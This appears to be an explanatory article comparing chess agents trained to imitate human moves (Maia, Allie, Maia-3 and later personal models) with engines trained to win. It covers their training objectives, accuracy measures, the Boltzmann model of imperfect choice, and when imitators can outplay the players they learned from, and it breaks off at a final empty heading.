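# Game agents trained on human play and agents trained to win: what the difference shows about modelling imperfect decision-makers

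## Playing to win and playing like a person

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves to get the best result it can from the game. Well-known engines such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero play far better than any human. Researchers have also built chess programs that predict the move a player of a given strength will make in a given position, including bad moves. These human-trained agents learn from records of games between people. Maia, from 2020, predicts moves, and Allie, from 2024, also predicts how long a player will think and when the player will resign.

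An agent trained on human play is in effect a model of someone who is trying to achieve something and often fails. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have long wanted such models, and have usually started with a formula for how people choose. A human-trained agent instead learns from a very large number of actual choices. Whether it teaches us anything about the people who made those choices is less clear, and depends first on the training objective.

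### Policy, value and search

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In chess, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of move $a$ in position $s$. An engine's policy may put nearly all the probability on one move. The policy of "players rated 1500" spreads it over more moves, because different people at that level play different moves and the same person might choose differently next week.

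The value of a position is the expected result of the game from there. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, so a value of 0.6 means an average result of 0.6 over many games from that position. That average depends on who plays the rest of the game. AlphaZero, the program in the paper, learns values from games against itself, so its values estimate the result when AlphaZero plays both sides. Two beginners could have even chances in an endgame that AlphaZero wins every time.

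Engines improve on a first estimate by tree search. The program examines its own moves, then the replies to each, then its answers to those replies, and works back from the positions at the ends of the branches. The simplest version, minimax, assumes that each side picks its best move. According to the Stockfish documentation, White has 20 legal moves at the start, and a complete search can reach a depth of only perhaps eight or ten half-moves. Practical engines therefore discard most branches early and follow a few much further.

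AlphaZero searches more selectively. It repeatedly simulates continuations, and at each step it favours moves that its policy rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom tried. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the policy as weighting candidate moves at "first glance". Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second in chess, compared with 70 million for the Stockfish of the time.

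### The two objectives

An engine's objective fits on one line. If $z$ is the result of the game, the engine wants the policy

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid \pi\,],$$

that is, the policy with the highest expected result. *Diversifying AI* (2023) writes this in the general form of reinforcement learning, as a sum of rewards collected over time, but in chess the only reward arrives at the end, so the sum collapses to $z$. Nothing in the expression refers to people.

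For a human-trained agent, take a collection of recorded decisions, each a position $s_i$ and the move $a_i$ that somebody played in it. Training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that make the recorded moves as probable as possible:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \sum_{i} \log p_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with and has its maximum in the same place. Learning a policy this way is called behavioural cloning. The formula does not include the result of the game, so a move that threw away a winning position counts as much as the move that reached it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, describe the change as a shift from asking which move a player should make to asking "What move will a human at this skill level play?"

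*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) adds two further terms to Allie's training loss, the squared errors of its predictions of the player's thinking time and of the final result. The second term trains the network to estimate who will win but does not reward it for choosing winning moves.

The contrast is easy to draw too sharply, though. AlphaZero's network also learns by imitation. Leaving aside a small penalty on the size of the network's weights, Silver and colleagues minimise

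$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\, \log p(a),$$

where $v$ is the predicted result, $p$ the network's policy and $\pi_{\text{search}}$ the probabilities that come out of the tree search. Put the human's recorded move where $\pi_{\text{search}}$ stands and the result is close to Allie's formula without the clock. AlphaZero copies its own search, which usually sees further than the network's first glance, and as the network improves the search improves with it. Human games give a target that stays where it is.

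### Ratings, centipawns and blunders

Chess players carry a rating, a single number for strength. Under the Elo system, a player rated $R$ who meets an opponent rated $R'$ has the expected score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}},$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points about 0.76. Ratings rise and fall with results, and a win over a much stronger opponent earns more than a win over a weaker one. Only differences within one pool of players mean anything, so a 1500 on one website need not be a 1500 on another. On Lichess, a free chess site that uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put the mean at 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

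Individual moves are measured on a different scale. Engines traditionally report evaluations in pawns or hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns, and a move's centipawn loss is how much worse it is than the engine's best move. In a sample game from the Lichess database, White has eleven seconds left in a roughly level position, evaluated at −0.12 from White's side. White spends nine of those seconds on a pawn move, and the evaluation falls to −4.14. If the best move would have kept the evaluation at −0.12, the pawn move lost 402 centipawns.

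How bad is 402 centipawns? It depends where one starts, which is why Lichess converts evaluations into winning chances before judging anything:

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208 \,\times\, \text{centipawns}}}.$$

By this formula, the move White played after nine seconds of thought cut White's winning chances from about 49% to 18%. A drop of 300 centipawns lowers a player's winning chances by about 25 percentage points from a level position, but by only about six from +900. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 points or more, a threshold set by convention. They take the chances from the results of real games. Websites add blunder labels after Stockfish has evaluated the moves, because Stockfish does not produce the labels.

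The same evaluation can also imply different results depending on who is playing. In current versions of Stockfish, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and zero means an almost certain draw. Lichess fits its curve to games among players rated 2300, and treats a level position as 50% and +1.00 as about 59%.

### Why study this in games

Mistakes are much easier to identify in chess than in most of life, where an outsider rarely knows what a person wanted, what the alternatives were, or how each would have turned out. In chess, the rules fix the objective, and a strong engine can score every legal move, usually far more accurately than the player can.

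Chess also provides a large quantity of data. Lichess offers 7,949,495,674 rated standard games for download, running to June 2026, with clock times to the second since April 2017 and Stockfish evaluations for about 6% of games. Games in Zhang and colleagues' training set average roughly 70 moves, and at that rate the whole archive holds about half a trillion decisions. A few of the players are programs, which Lichess marks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess for this abundance and because its players range from complete amateurs to world champions, so researchers can model human error at many different levels.

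Stockfish can judge whether a move is sound but not how difficult it is to find, as Lichess notes in explaining its accuracy score. Two moves may each lower a player's evaluation by 200 centipawns, one because the refutation is nine half-moves deep and the other because the player left a queen hanging. Agreement with an engine and resemblance to a person are different measurements, and *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) puts them in separate categories in its survey of 84 recent groups of chess studies.

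The official objective also leaves out some of what players want and face. A player who runs out of time loses, but an engine's evaluation of a position doesn't account for the clock. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg exclude the fastest games because players in them often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves, and they drop moves made with under 30 seconds remaining. Resigning turns a probable loss into a certain one, and the scoring rules never reward it; Zhang and colleagues describe it as a concession made out of respect for the opponent. People also play to try out an opening, to learn, or to have an exciting half hour, and $z$ captures none of this.

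### Three ideas about imperfect choice

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, knowledge, attention or computation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that economists assumed an ideal chooser with more information and calculating power than any person has. He proposed modelling people who simplify, for instance by taking the first option that meets a standard they have set. Chess engines are limited too, since neither they nor people can search the game to the end. Ciancarini and Pareschi treat the allocation of limited reasoning to promising moves as a problem that people and programs share but handle differently.

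The Boltzmann model is a formula for choosing imperfectly. If $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$, the model gives it probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a')}}.$$

$\beta$ sets how closely choices follow value. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action is chosen almost every time. In between, small mistakes are more likely than large ones. The model is popular largely because it is a reasonable first guess about people and has only one parameter.

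Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's observed behaviour and looks for the reward function, or definition of success, that the person was pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inferring the reward function requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions, and the Boltzmann model is a common one. If the assumption is wrong, a habitual mistake can look like a preference, and the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

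### An invented position

In an invented example, a player has three moves, A, B and C. An engine values them at 0.80, 0.74 and 0.30, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Players at one rating choose A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15%. By the ten-point convention, C is a blunder because it gives up 0.50. Most of these players choose B, which gives up only 0.06 and is an inaccuracy at worst.

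An engine always plays A, so it matches these players' choice in 25% of cases. A human-trained agent with enough data on the position would learn the probabilities 25%, 60% and 15%, because these maximise the sum of logarithms above. Its most probable move would be B, so its move-matching accuracy, the share of cases in which a model's most probable move is the one the human played, would be 60%. No model given only the position and the rating could score higher here.

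The Boltzmann model cannot reproduce the pattern. Divide the probability it gives B by the probability it gives A, and the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = e^{\beta(0.74 - 0.80)} = e^{-0.06\beta}.$$

For every positive $\beta$ this is less than 1, so A is always likelier than B. The players' actual ratio is 0.60/0.25, or 2.4. Trying different values of $\beta$ shows how far off the model stays:

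| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players (invented) | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1.8 (best fit) | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| Boltzmann, β = 4 | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 64% | 35% | 0.4% |

The share for B peaks at about 41%, near $\beta = 4$, and falls on either side. A negative $\beta$ can match the ratio of 2.4, but only at about −14.6, where C, the blunder, becomes hundreds of times likelier than B. Assuming that the group mixes careful and careless players does not help either, because under the Boltzmann model each player would choose A at least as often as B, and so would the group on average.

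The error in this example is therefore systematic, because it favours B and more random noise would not produce it. Perhaps B is a natural developing move and A looks as if it loses a piece. Or A may be worth 0.80 only to someone who can find the difficult follow-up. In that case, players at this rating may be right to avoid it, and the mistake is to judge them by values that assume an engine will finish the game. An observer who trusted both the Boltzmann model and the assumption that people most value what they choose most often would instead conclude that these players want what B gives them.

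## How a network learns to predict human moves

If thousands of players had reached the invented position, anyone could estimate the three percentages by counting their moves. But almost every chess position beyond the opening is new, so a model has to apply what it learned from other positions. A neural network does this by using the same weights for every position.

Training adjusts those weights after each batch of recorded moves. The network gives every move $a$ a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities $p(a)$ that add up to one. If the player chose $a^{*}$, the rule for increasing $\log p(a^{*})$ pushes each score by an amount proportional to

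$$\mathbb{1}[a = a^{*}] - p(a),$$

where the first term is 1 for the move played and 0 for every other move. The played move's score goes up and the rest go down, with the largest drops for moves the network had rated likely. Players in the invented position choose B 60% of the time, so the average push on B is $0.60 - p(B)$, which disappears once the network gives B exactly 60%.

### Weakened engines and Maia

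Before Maia, people who wanted a beatable computer opponent usually played a weakened engine, typically one limited in how many half-moves ahead it could search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this limit also makes an engine choose the moves humans play. They ran Stockfish with depth limits from 1 to 15 on positions from nine rating bands, 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each.

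Stockfish matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. In the rating band where each version did best, accuracy was 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15, so it did not rise steadily with depth. Every version matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100. The strongest version available would therefore be the best Stockfish for predicting a weak player, even though it plays far better than that player.

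Weak players make plenty of good moves, many of them obvious, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece. A strong engine finds all of these. Weakening it improves its predictions of weak players' moves only if its new mistakes are the ones people make, and there is no reason to expect that from limiting its search depth. A depth limit cuts off every line of play at roughly the same distance, so the engine still finds an unnatural move if the benefit comes within that distance. A club player may follow a long series of exchanges correctly and then overlook a bishop retreating to take a piece.

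Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method, can be weakened by using a copy of its network from earlier in training. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried eight such copies. The best matched 46% of human moves, and each copy matched about the same share of moves at every player rating. For example, one intermediate copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Maia uses the same type of network as Leela but is trained on human games instead of self-play games. Each of the nine Maia networks was trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. To predict a move, the network takes the position and assigns a probability to each possible move, without search. Adding even ten steps of tree search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

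Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated close to the band it learned from, usually one band higher. Maia 1100 peaked at 50.8% accuracy and Maia 1900 at 52.9%. The worst pairing, Maia 1900 predicting players rated 1100, reached 46%, as good as the best result for any engine. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela at almost every size of mistake.

The networks' agreement with one another is perhaps more informative about people. Any two Maia networks chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, so players hundreds of rating points apart have much in common in how they play. Maia 1100 agreed with the strongest copy of Leela 57% of the time, but only 32% of the time with the weakest. If Maia 1100 is a fair model of the players it was trained on, they play more like a superhuman engine than like a half-trained one.

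Nine separate networks are a clumsy way to represent skill. A player whose rating rises from 1599 to 1600 moves to a different model, and each network has to learn chess separately. Maia-2, from 2024, replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings, still grouped into bands, as input.

### Allie: a game as a sequence of words

Allie's method comes from language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Zhang and colleagues write each move as a starting square and a destination, which gives a vocabulary of 1,968 possible moves. The network receives the list of moves so far instead of a picture of the board. The list determines where every piece stands.

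In front of the moves come the time control and the two players' ratings. A separate vocabulary item for each rating would leave too few games per item, and nothing would tell the network that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same. Allie instead learns two lists of numbers, $e_{\text{weak}}$ for a rating of 500 and $e_{\text{strong}}$ for 3000, and mixes them. For a player rated $k$,

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

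A 1500-rated player gets $\gamma = 0.6$, a mixture of 60% weak and 40% strong. The network automatically applies what it learns from players rated 1480 and 1520 to players rated 1500.

The sequence goes into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 355 million parameters. Its starting weights came from GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. Three small output layers, or heads, sit on top. One gives a probability for each possible next move, with resignation as one more item on the list. The other two predict the thinking time and the result, which supply the two extra terms in Allie's loss. Written out in full, the loss is

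$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{\text{games}} \sum_i \Big[ -\log p_\theta(m_i \mid m_{<i}) + \big(t_\theta(m_{<i}) - t_i\big)^2 + \big(v_\theta(m_{<i}) - v\big)^2 \Big].$$

Here $m_i$ is the $i$-th move, $m_{<i}$ the moves before it, $t_i$ the time the player took, and $v$ the result, from −1 for a Black win to 1 for a White win. Training uses all three errors to adjust the same transformer, so features that help predict the result or the time taken are also available for predicting the move.

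Zhang and colleagues trained the network on Lichess blitz games from 2022, in which players usually have three to five minutes each. They removed some of the games at common ratings so that each 100-point band had roughly the same number, which left 91 million games. Training made about 40 passes through them.

Nobody programmed the rules into Allie, but its top choice was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves. In random games, the figure fell to 96.6% when the king was in check, which leaves few legal moves. The network had evidently learned how the pieces move, though a little less reliably in situations that people seldom reach.

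### Maia-3: the board as 64 squares

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, went back to giving the network the board position. Their human-trained agent, Maia-3, is also a transformer, but its input items are the 64 squares. Twelve numbers describe what stands on each square, one for each type of piece in each colour, and all are zero if the square is empty. The network receives these numbers for the current position and the seven before it, making 96 per square. It also receives 128 numbers for each player's rating, mixed from a list for weak players and a list for strong players, much as in Allie.

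A transformer repeatedly updates its representation of each item with information from the others, using weights that the network calculates. Nearby words often matter most in a text, but distant squares can matter in chess, where a bishop in one corner attacks the opposite corner if nothing is in the way. Monroe and colleagues therefore add a term to the weights, which the network computes from the whole position. In one of their examples, this term links a rook to the squares a rook's move away, while the ordinary weights pick out important pieces. Together they pick out a pinned knight that the rook attacks. Without the term, the accuracy of a small version of Maia-3 falls from 55.4% to 54.7%.

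The output is a 64-by-64 table of scores, with a row for each starting square and a column for each destination, plus a few extra scores for pawn promotions. Another head predicts the game's result, as in Allie.

Monroe and colleagues trained the same design on games that Leela had played against itself, and the resulting network made Leela over 100 Elo points stronger. Leela configurations with networks of this design later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The design therefore suits both predicting human moves and playing to win, and the moves used for training determine which of the two a network learns.

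### Scores on the same positions

The best comparison of these models uses 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues took from 2022 blitz games. Monroe and colleagues report the following accuracies, each with a margin of 0.1 points:

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
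| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million |

With search, Allie reaches 55.9% accuracy. GPT-3.5, a general language model that predicts moves by continuing the written record of a game, beats both earlier Maia models. It wasn't built for chess, though its training data may have included many games. Maia is at some disadvantage in this comparison because its networks only go up to a rating of 1900, and the test includes much stronger players.

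Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size helped little and concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit. Maia-3's results complicate that conclusion, because its 5-million-parameter version nearly matches a network 70 times larger. This suggests that how a network receives the position matters more than its size, although some of Maia-3's lead may come from training on different games, from 2023 to 2025.

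The set leaves out each side's first five moves, because players often know these by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, which are harder to predict from the position. These choices affect the score. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, reproduced Maia-3's 57.1% and then assembled a different test set from games played in May 2026. It includes bullet games, in which players have a minute or two, and moves made in time trouble. On this set, a network of the Maia-3 type without clock information scored 54.2% when players had more than half their time left and 58.6% when they had between a fifth and a half. That 4.4-point difference within one network is larger than the gap between Allie and Maia-3. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy also rises as games go on and jumps in the last few moves.

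This is why the table cannot include the 55.23% that *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports. The figure comes from rapid games, where players have around ten minutes or more, with its own mix of player ratings. Otter is a 15-million-parameter network that takes the last 20 moves and the clock as input, and its paper presents the result as an improvement on Maia-2 and the state of the art. Otter may well be better than Maia-2, and running both on the same positions would settle the question.

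### What accuracy leaves out

In real games, as in the invented position, people's choices vary too much for any model to reach 100% accuracy. Nobody knows the ceiling, because measuring it would require the same kind of player to face each position many times. Monroe and colleagues estimate that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players. They suggest that such play is simple to model but inconsistent, so a larger network has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent but have subtler reasons for their moves. Increasing the network's size helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones, which fits this explanation.

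Accuracy also ignores everything except the model's top choice. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, who steer a Leela network with written prompts, add a measure they call expected accuracy: the average probability that the model gave to the move the human played. This takes account of the other moves, but it has a flaw of its own, which the invented position makes visible. Suppose three models give moves A, B and C the probabilities in the left-hand column, while real players choose them 25%, 60% and 15% of the time:

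| Model's probabilities | Top-move accuracy | Expected accuracy | Average of −log p (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 60%, 15% | 60% | 44.5% | 0.94 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 60% | 56% | 1.26 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 60% | 36% | 1.03 |

Both models have the same top-move accuracy. The overconfident one has higher expected accuracy, and a model that always played B would score higher still. Only the logarithmic measure, which these networks minimise in training, gives the correct probabilities the best score. The difference is serious for anyone estimating how often players blunder, because the overconfident model plays the blunder, move C, a third as often as people do.

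Networks that predict human moves with similar accuracy can still differ in how often they blunder. Dziwniel and Lu trained one network without clock information and a second with it. The second was only slightly more accurate overall, at 56.2% against 55.5%. They then drew moves at random according to each network's probabilities, in positions where the players had less than 5% of their time left. The humans had blundered in 11.6% of these positions, while the network with the clock blundered in 11.4% and the one without it in 9.5%.

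Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that accuracy at predicting moves is a poor measure of a player's style. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 chess champions of the twentieth century, which raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a tree search cut accuracy to 26.3%, but the version with search came closest to the champions by their own measure of style.

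The measure compresses each move, together with the board before and after it, to a point on a flat map. It divides the map into 225 cells and compares how often the player's moves and the model's moves land in each. The result, a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two patterns are identical. When a champion's own games were split into two sets, the sets differed by 0.046 on average. The adapted model differed from the champion by 0.141 without search and 0.101 with it.

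This is weak evidence that search made the model more like the champions, because with search it chose a different move from theirs almost three times out of four. With only 225 cells for all of chess, very different moves can fall in the same cell. Sogliuzzo and colleagues themselves warn that search and compression may have smoothed out the differences. Their objection to accuracy is still valid, but a logarithmic score on individual moves addresses it more directly.

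### Why earlier positions help

A model predicts human chess moves more accurately when its input includes earlier positions. Perfect play requires only the current position and a few extra facts, such as whether the king may still castle and whether a position has repeated. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Increasing the number from seven to 31 brought no further improvement.

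The reason becomes clearer if $k$ stands for whatever the rating leaves out about the player, such as habits, the current plan, or a threat they have failed to notice. If $s$ is the position and $h$ the moves that led to it, then

$$p(a \mid s, h) = \sum_k p(a \mid s, k)\; p(k \mid s, h).$$

The probability of a move depends on how each sort of player moves in the position and how likely this player is to be of that sort. The game's history changes the second factor. Somebody who has spent three moves bringing pieces towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack, whereas another player with the same position might defend. For an engine, the best move is the same in either case.

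Monroe and colleagues similarly suggest that past positions help because they give the network information about the player. In their tests, the benefit shrank steadily as ratings rose, as one would expect if players of the same rating differ more from each other at lower ratings. Some of the gain may simply come from details of the game that the current position doesn't show. Maia-3's input does not state castling rights or whether a pawn can capture *en passant*, and earlier positions partly reveal both, though such cases are rare. The previous position also shows the opponent's last move, which people tend to respond to.

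Move history also improved prediction in other experiments, but by different amounts. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gained about three points by giving Maia the last 12 half-moves. (Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a model without history, so it is unclear whether the version that scored 51.6% had this input.) Kumar S reports a gain of 5.24 points from the last 20 moves in rapid games. The gain depends partly on how good the network was without the history, so the larger figure doesn't necessarily mean that history matters more in slower games.

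### Models of individual players

Players with similar ratings can play quite differently, so a natural next step is to model one person. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020, final version 2022) does this by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on one player's games. The method always starts from Maia 1900, even for much weaker players. The choice of starting network made little difference, and keeping some of its layers fixed made the results worse.

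Fine-tuning improved accuracy by four to five percentage points, but it needed at least 5,000 games from the player, and few people have played that many. With 1,000 games, the personal model often did worse than ordinary Maia. A network with millions of adjustable weights can fit chance details in a small set of games instead of the player's habits.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which needs far fewer games. It first trains Maia-2 to represent a set of "prototype" players, each with about 2,500 games. For a new player, another network identifies which prototypes the player resembles and uses them to produce a first estimate of a personal list of numbers, which replaces the usual rating input. Training then refines the estimate. As few as 20 games can be enough, because the system only has to find where the new player fits among the prototypes.

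However, a personal model can predict a player's moves better without having learned anything about their style. If the player is stronger than their rating suggests, merely correcting the rating will improve the predictions. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tries to separate style from this correction. Maia-3 stays fixed and receives the player's rating as usual. A small additional network then adjusts the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, using 32 numbers that describe the player. Since Maia-3 already accounts for the rating, those numbers should mostly capture something else.

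Carlson tested how well players' 32 numbers predicted their ratings. The numbers explained 12% of the variation in ratings for club players and 16% for players above 2500, against roughly zero when the ratings were shuffled. Style is therefore largely, though not completely, separate from strength in this model. Starting a new player from prototypes, as Maia4All does, gave better predictions in the first few games, but the numbers then contained about four times as much information about rating.

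Knowing the player lowered the logarithmic error by only 1.1% on average for club players. The gain was largest, at 1.39%, among those rated 1000 to 1250, and was only 0.28% near 2500. It began to appear after about 60 of a player's moves, or two games. Players of the same rating may be more alike than they think. But the earlier fine-tuning found much more individuality when it could change the whole network and had thousands of games to learn from, so 32 numbers may be too few to describe a player. The two projects used different players and different base models, so comparing their results can't show which explanation is right.

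In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested personal models by having them play each other. He chose eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, and trained a model of each, leaving out that player's games against the other seven. He then compared games between the models with 1,609 real games between the players.

One version of the models replaced the rating input with numbers for the individual player, which mainly improved the match with real wins, draws and losses. Another adjusted the five most likely moves and mainly improved the match with the openings the players chose. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one fitted the openings best, so the models had learned something specific to each person. One would most expect this in openings, because professionals prepare and repeat them. Hanna also used Stockfish to make poor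 moves less likely, so the games are not pure imitation.

### Go

Researchers working on Go had already seen that predicting experts and beating them are different skills. In 2017, while developing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other only on games against itself. The self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but it beat the other network. Some of the moves it failed to predict were presumably habits that professionals shared rather than the best play.

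KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, has had a separate network for imitating human players since 2024. As in Maia-3, the user can set the strength of the player to imitate. For professionals, the network also takes the year of the game as an input, which makes sense because the moves that experts favour in Go have changed a great deal, especially since players began to study with engines. Maia-3 does not take the year as an input, although chess grandmasters also study with engines.

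## How an imitation departs from the players it copies

A network trained on the games of players rated 1500 learns what share of them would choose each move in a position. Those shares may not describe any individual player. For example, players might choose move A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15%. Each player might choose among the moves in those proportions, or a quarter of the players might always play A, 60% always B and the rest always C. If each player meets the position only once, both groups produce the same records, and the network learns the same probabilities.

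Over a whole game, the network's mistakes would look very different from those of a player it copies. Someone who has never learned to watch for knight forks will keep falling for them, but a network that picks each move separately from the group's probabilities may avoid one fork and fall for the next, as if a different 1500-rated player chose each move. Taking the game's earlier moves into account would only partly fix this, because they identify the player only roughly.

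### Sampling and taking the top move

The network gives each move a probability, and there are different ways to choose a move from those probabilities. One is sampling, which draws a move at random according to the probabilities, so the network plays B in 60% of games and imitates the group's mix of moves. Another is to play the most probable move every time, so the network always plays B, the group's most common choice.

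Suppose that in each of many positions, 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six different errors. Suppose too that the players are equally skilled, so each finds the best move in about 40% of the positions. The best move is still the most common choice in every position, because each error attracts only 10% of players. A network that always plays the most common move therefore plays all these positions perfectly, which none of the players can do.

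The vote goes differently in the invented position, where 60% of players make the same mistake, B. Voting removes the errors that people make separately, but it makes the network repeat their most common error every time. The network always plays B and never A. It also never plays the blunder C, so its average result is slightly higher than the players', 0.74 compared with 0.69. It does better only because B is a small mistake. If B were worth 0.30 and C 0.74, the players would average 0.49 and the network 0.30.

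A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, covers the ground between sampling and voting. It changes the network's probabilities to

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ they stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the moves that were already likely, and near zero the top move takes everything:

| Temperature | Scattered errors: best move | Shared error: A | Shared error: B | Shared error: C |
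|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 14% | 81% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Real players make both idiosyncratic errors and common ones. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that each Maia plays above the rating band it learned from. They liken playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. They also report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. Most positions offer twenty or more legal moves, so many terrible blunders must be common, and a committee would vote for some of them.

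### Training on weak players and beating them

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when an imitator can outplay everyone it learned from. (Their first author is not the Zhang of the Allie paper.) They begin with a proof that sampling at temperature 1 cannot do it. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the policies of $k$ players and $R(f)$ the average result of policy $f$. With unlimited data, the network learns the average policy $\bar f$, and its result is the average of theirs:

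$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that imitates a group of players performs at their average level, which can't exceed that of the best player. It can outplay that player only by sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the group's most common moves, and this works only if those moves are better than the best player's own choices.

The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the recorded move in any position, but chess players reach some positions more often than others. A player who knows only the French Defence and one who knows only the Sicilian might each average 0.7 in positions from the familiar opening and 0.3 in positions from the other, or 0.5 over both. If each sticks to the familiar opening, the network trains on each opening's positions only from its specialist, and by sampling its moves it scores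 0.7 in both. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They show that, with two experts, it requires that the expert who is better on a question is, on the whole, more likely to have answered it.

For the chess experiment, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained separate networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters, read games as text one character at a time, and was not shown the board. At temperature 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. By the Elo formula, a 1500 player should score about 95% against a player rated 1000. At temperature 1 the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature.

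These ratings are somewhat indirect. The networks played 300 games each against three weakened levels of Stockfish, whose own ratings came from games against Maia bots, so no person played in either set of games. But an error of a few dozen points would not explain a gain of several hundred.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In games by the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from 22.6% to 29.6%. Since the network still chose a different move from Stockfish most of the time, much of its improvement must have come from playing fewer bad moves. The paper describes the effect only as the removal of errors and offers no evidence that the network found solutions a human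 expert could not have found.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network capped at 1500 gained nothing because 1500-rated players as a group lack knowledge that 2000-rated players have, and a vote among them cannot supply it. A 1000-rated player, in their view, is more like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips. In support, they found that the recorded moves in common positions became less varied as the cap rose.

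The explanation is plausible, but the measurement can't establish it. Variety can be counted only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game, where most of these slips presumably happen. The count also doesn't show whether the varied moves are good or bad. Two networks with different caps both stopped near 1500, so the limit might come from using a fairly small network that plays without a board.

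Abreu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where they controlled the errors. They invented a set of facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% correctly at temperature 0 but stayed close to the experts' level at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may fail.

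### Too weak against strong players

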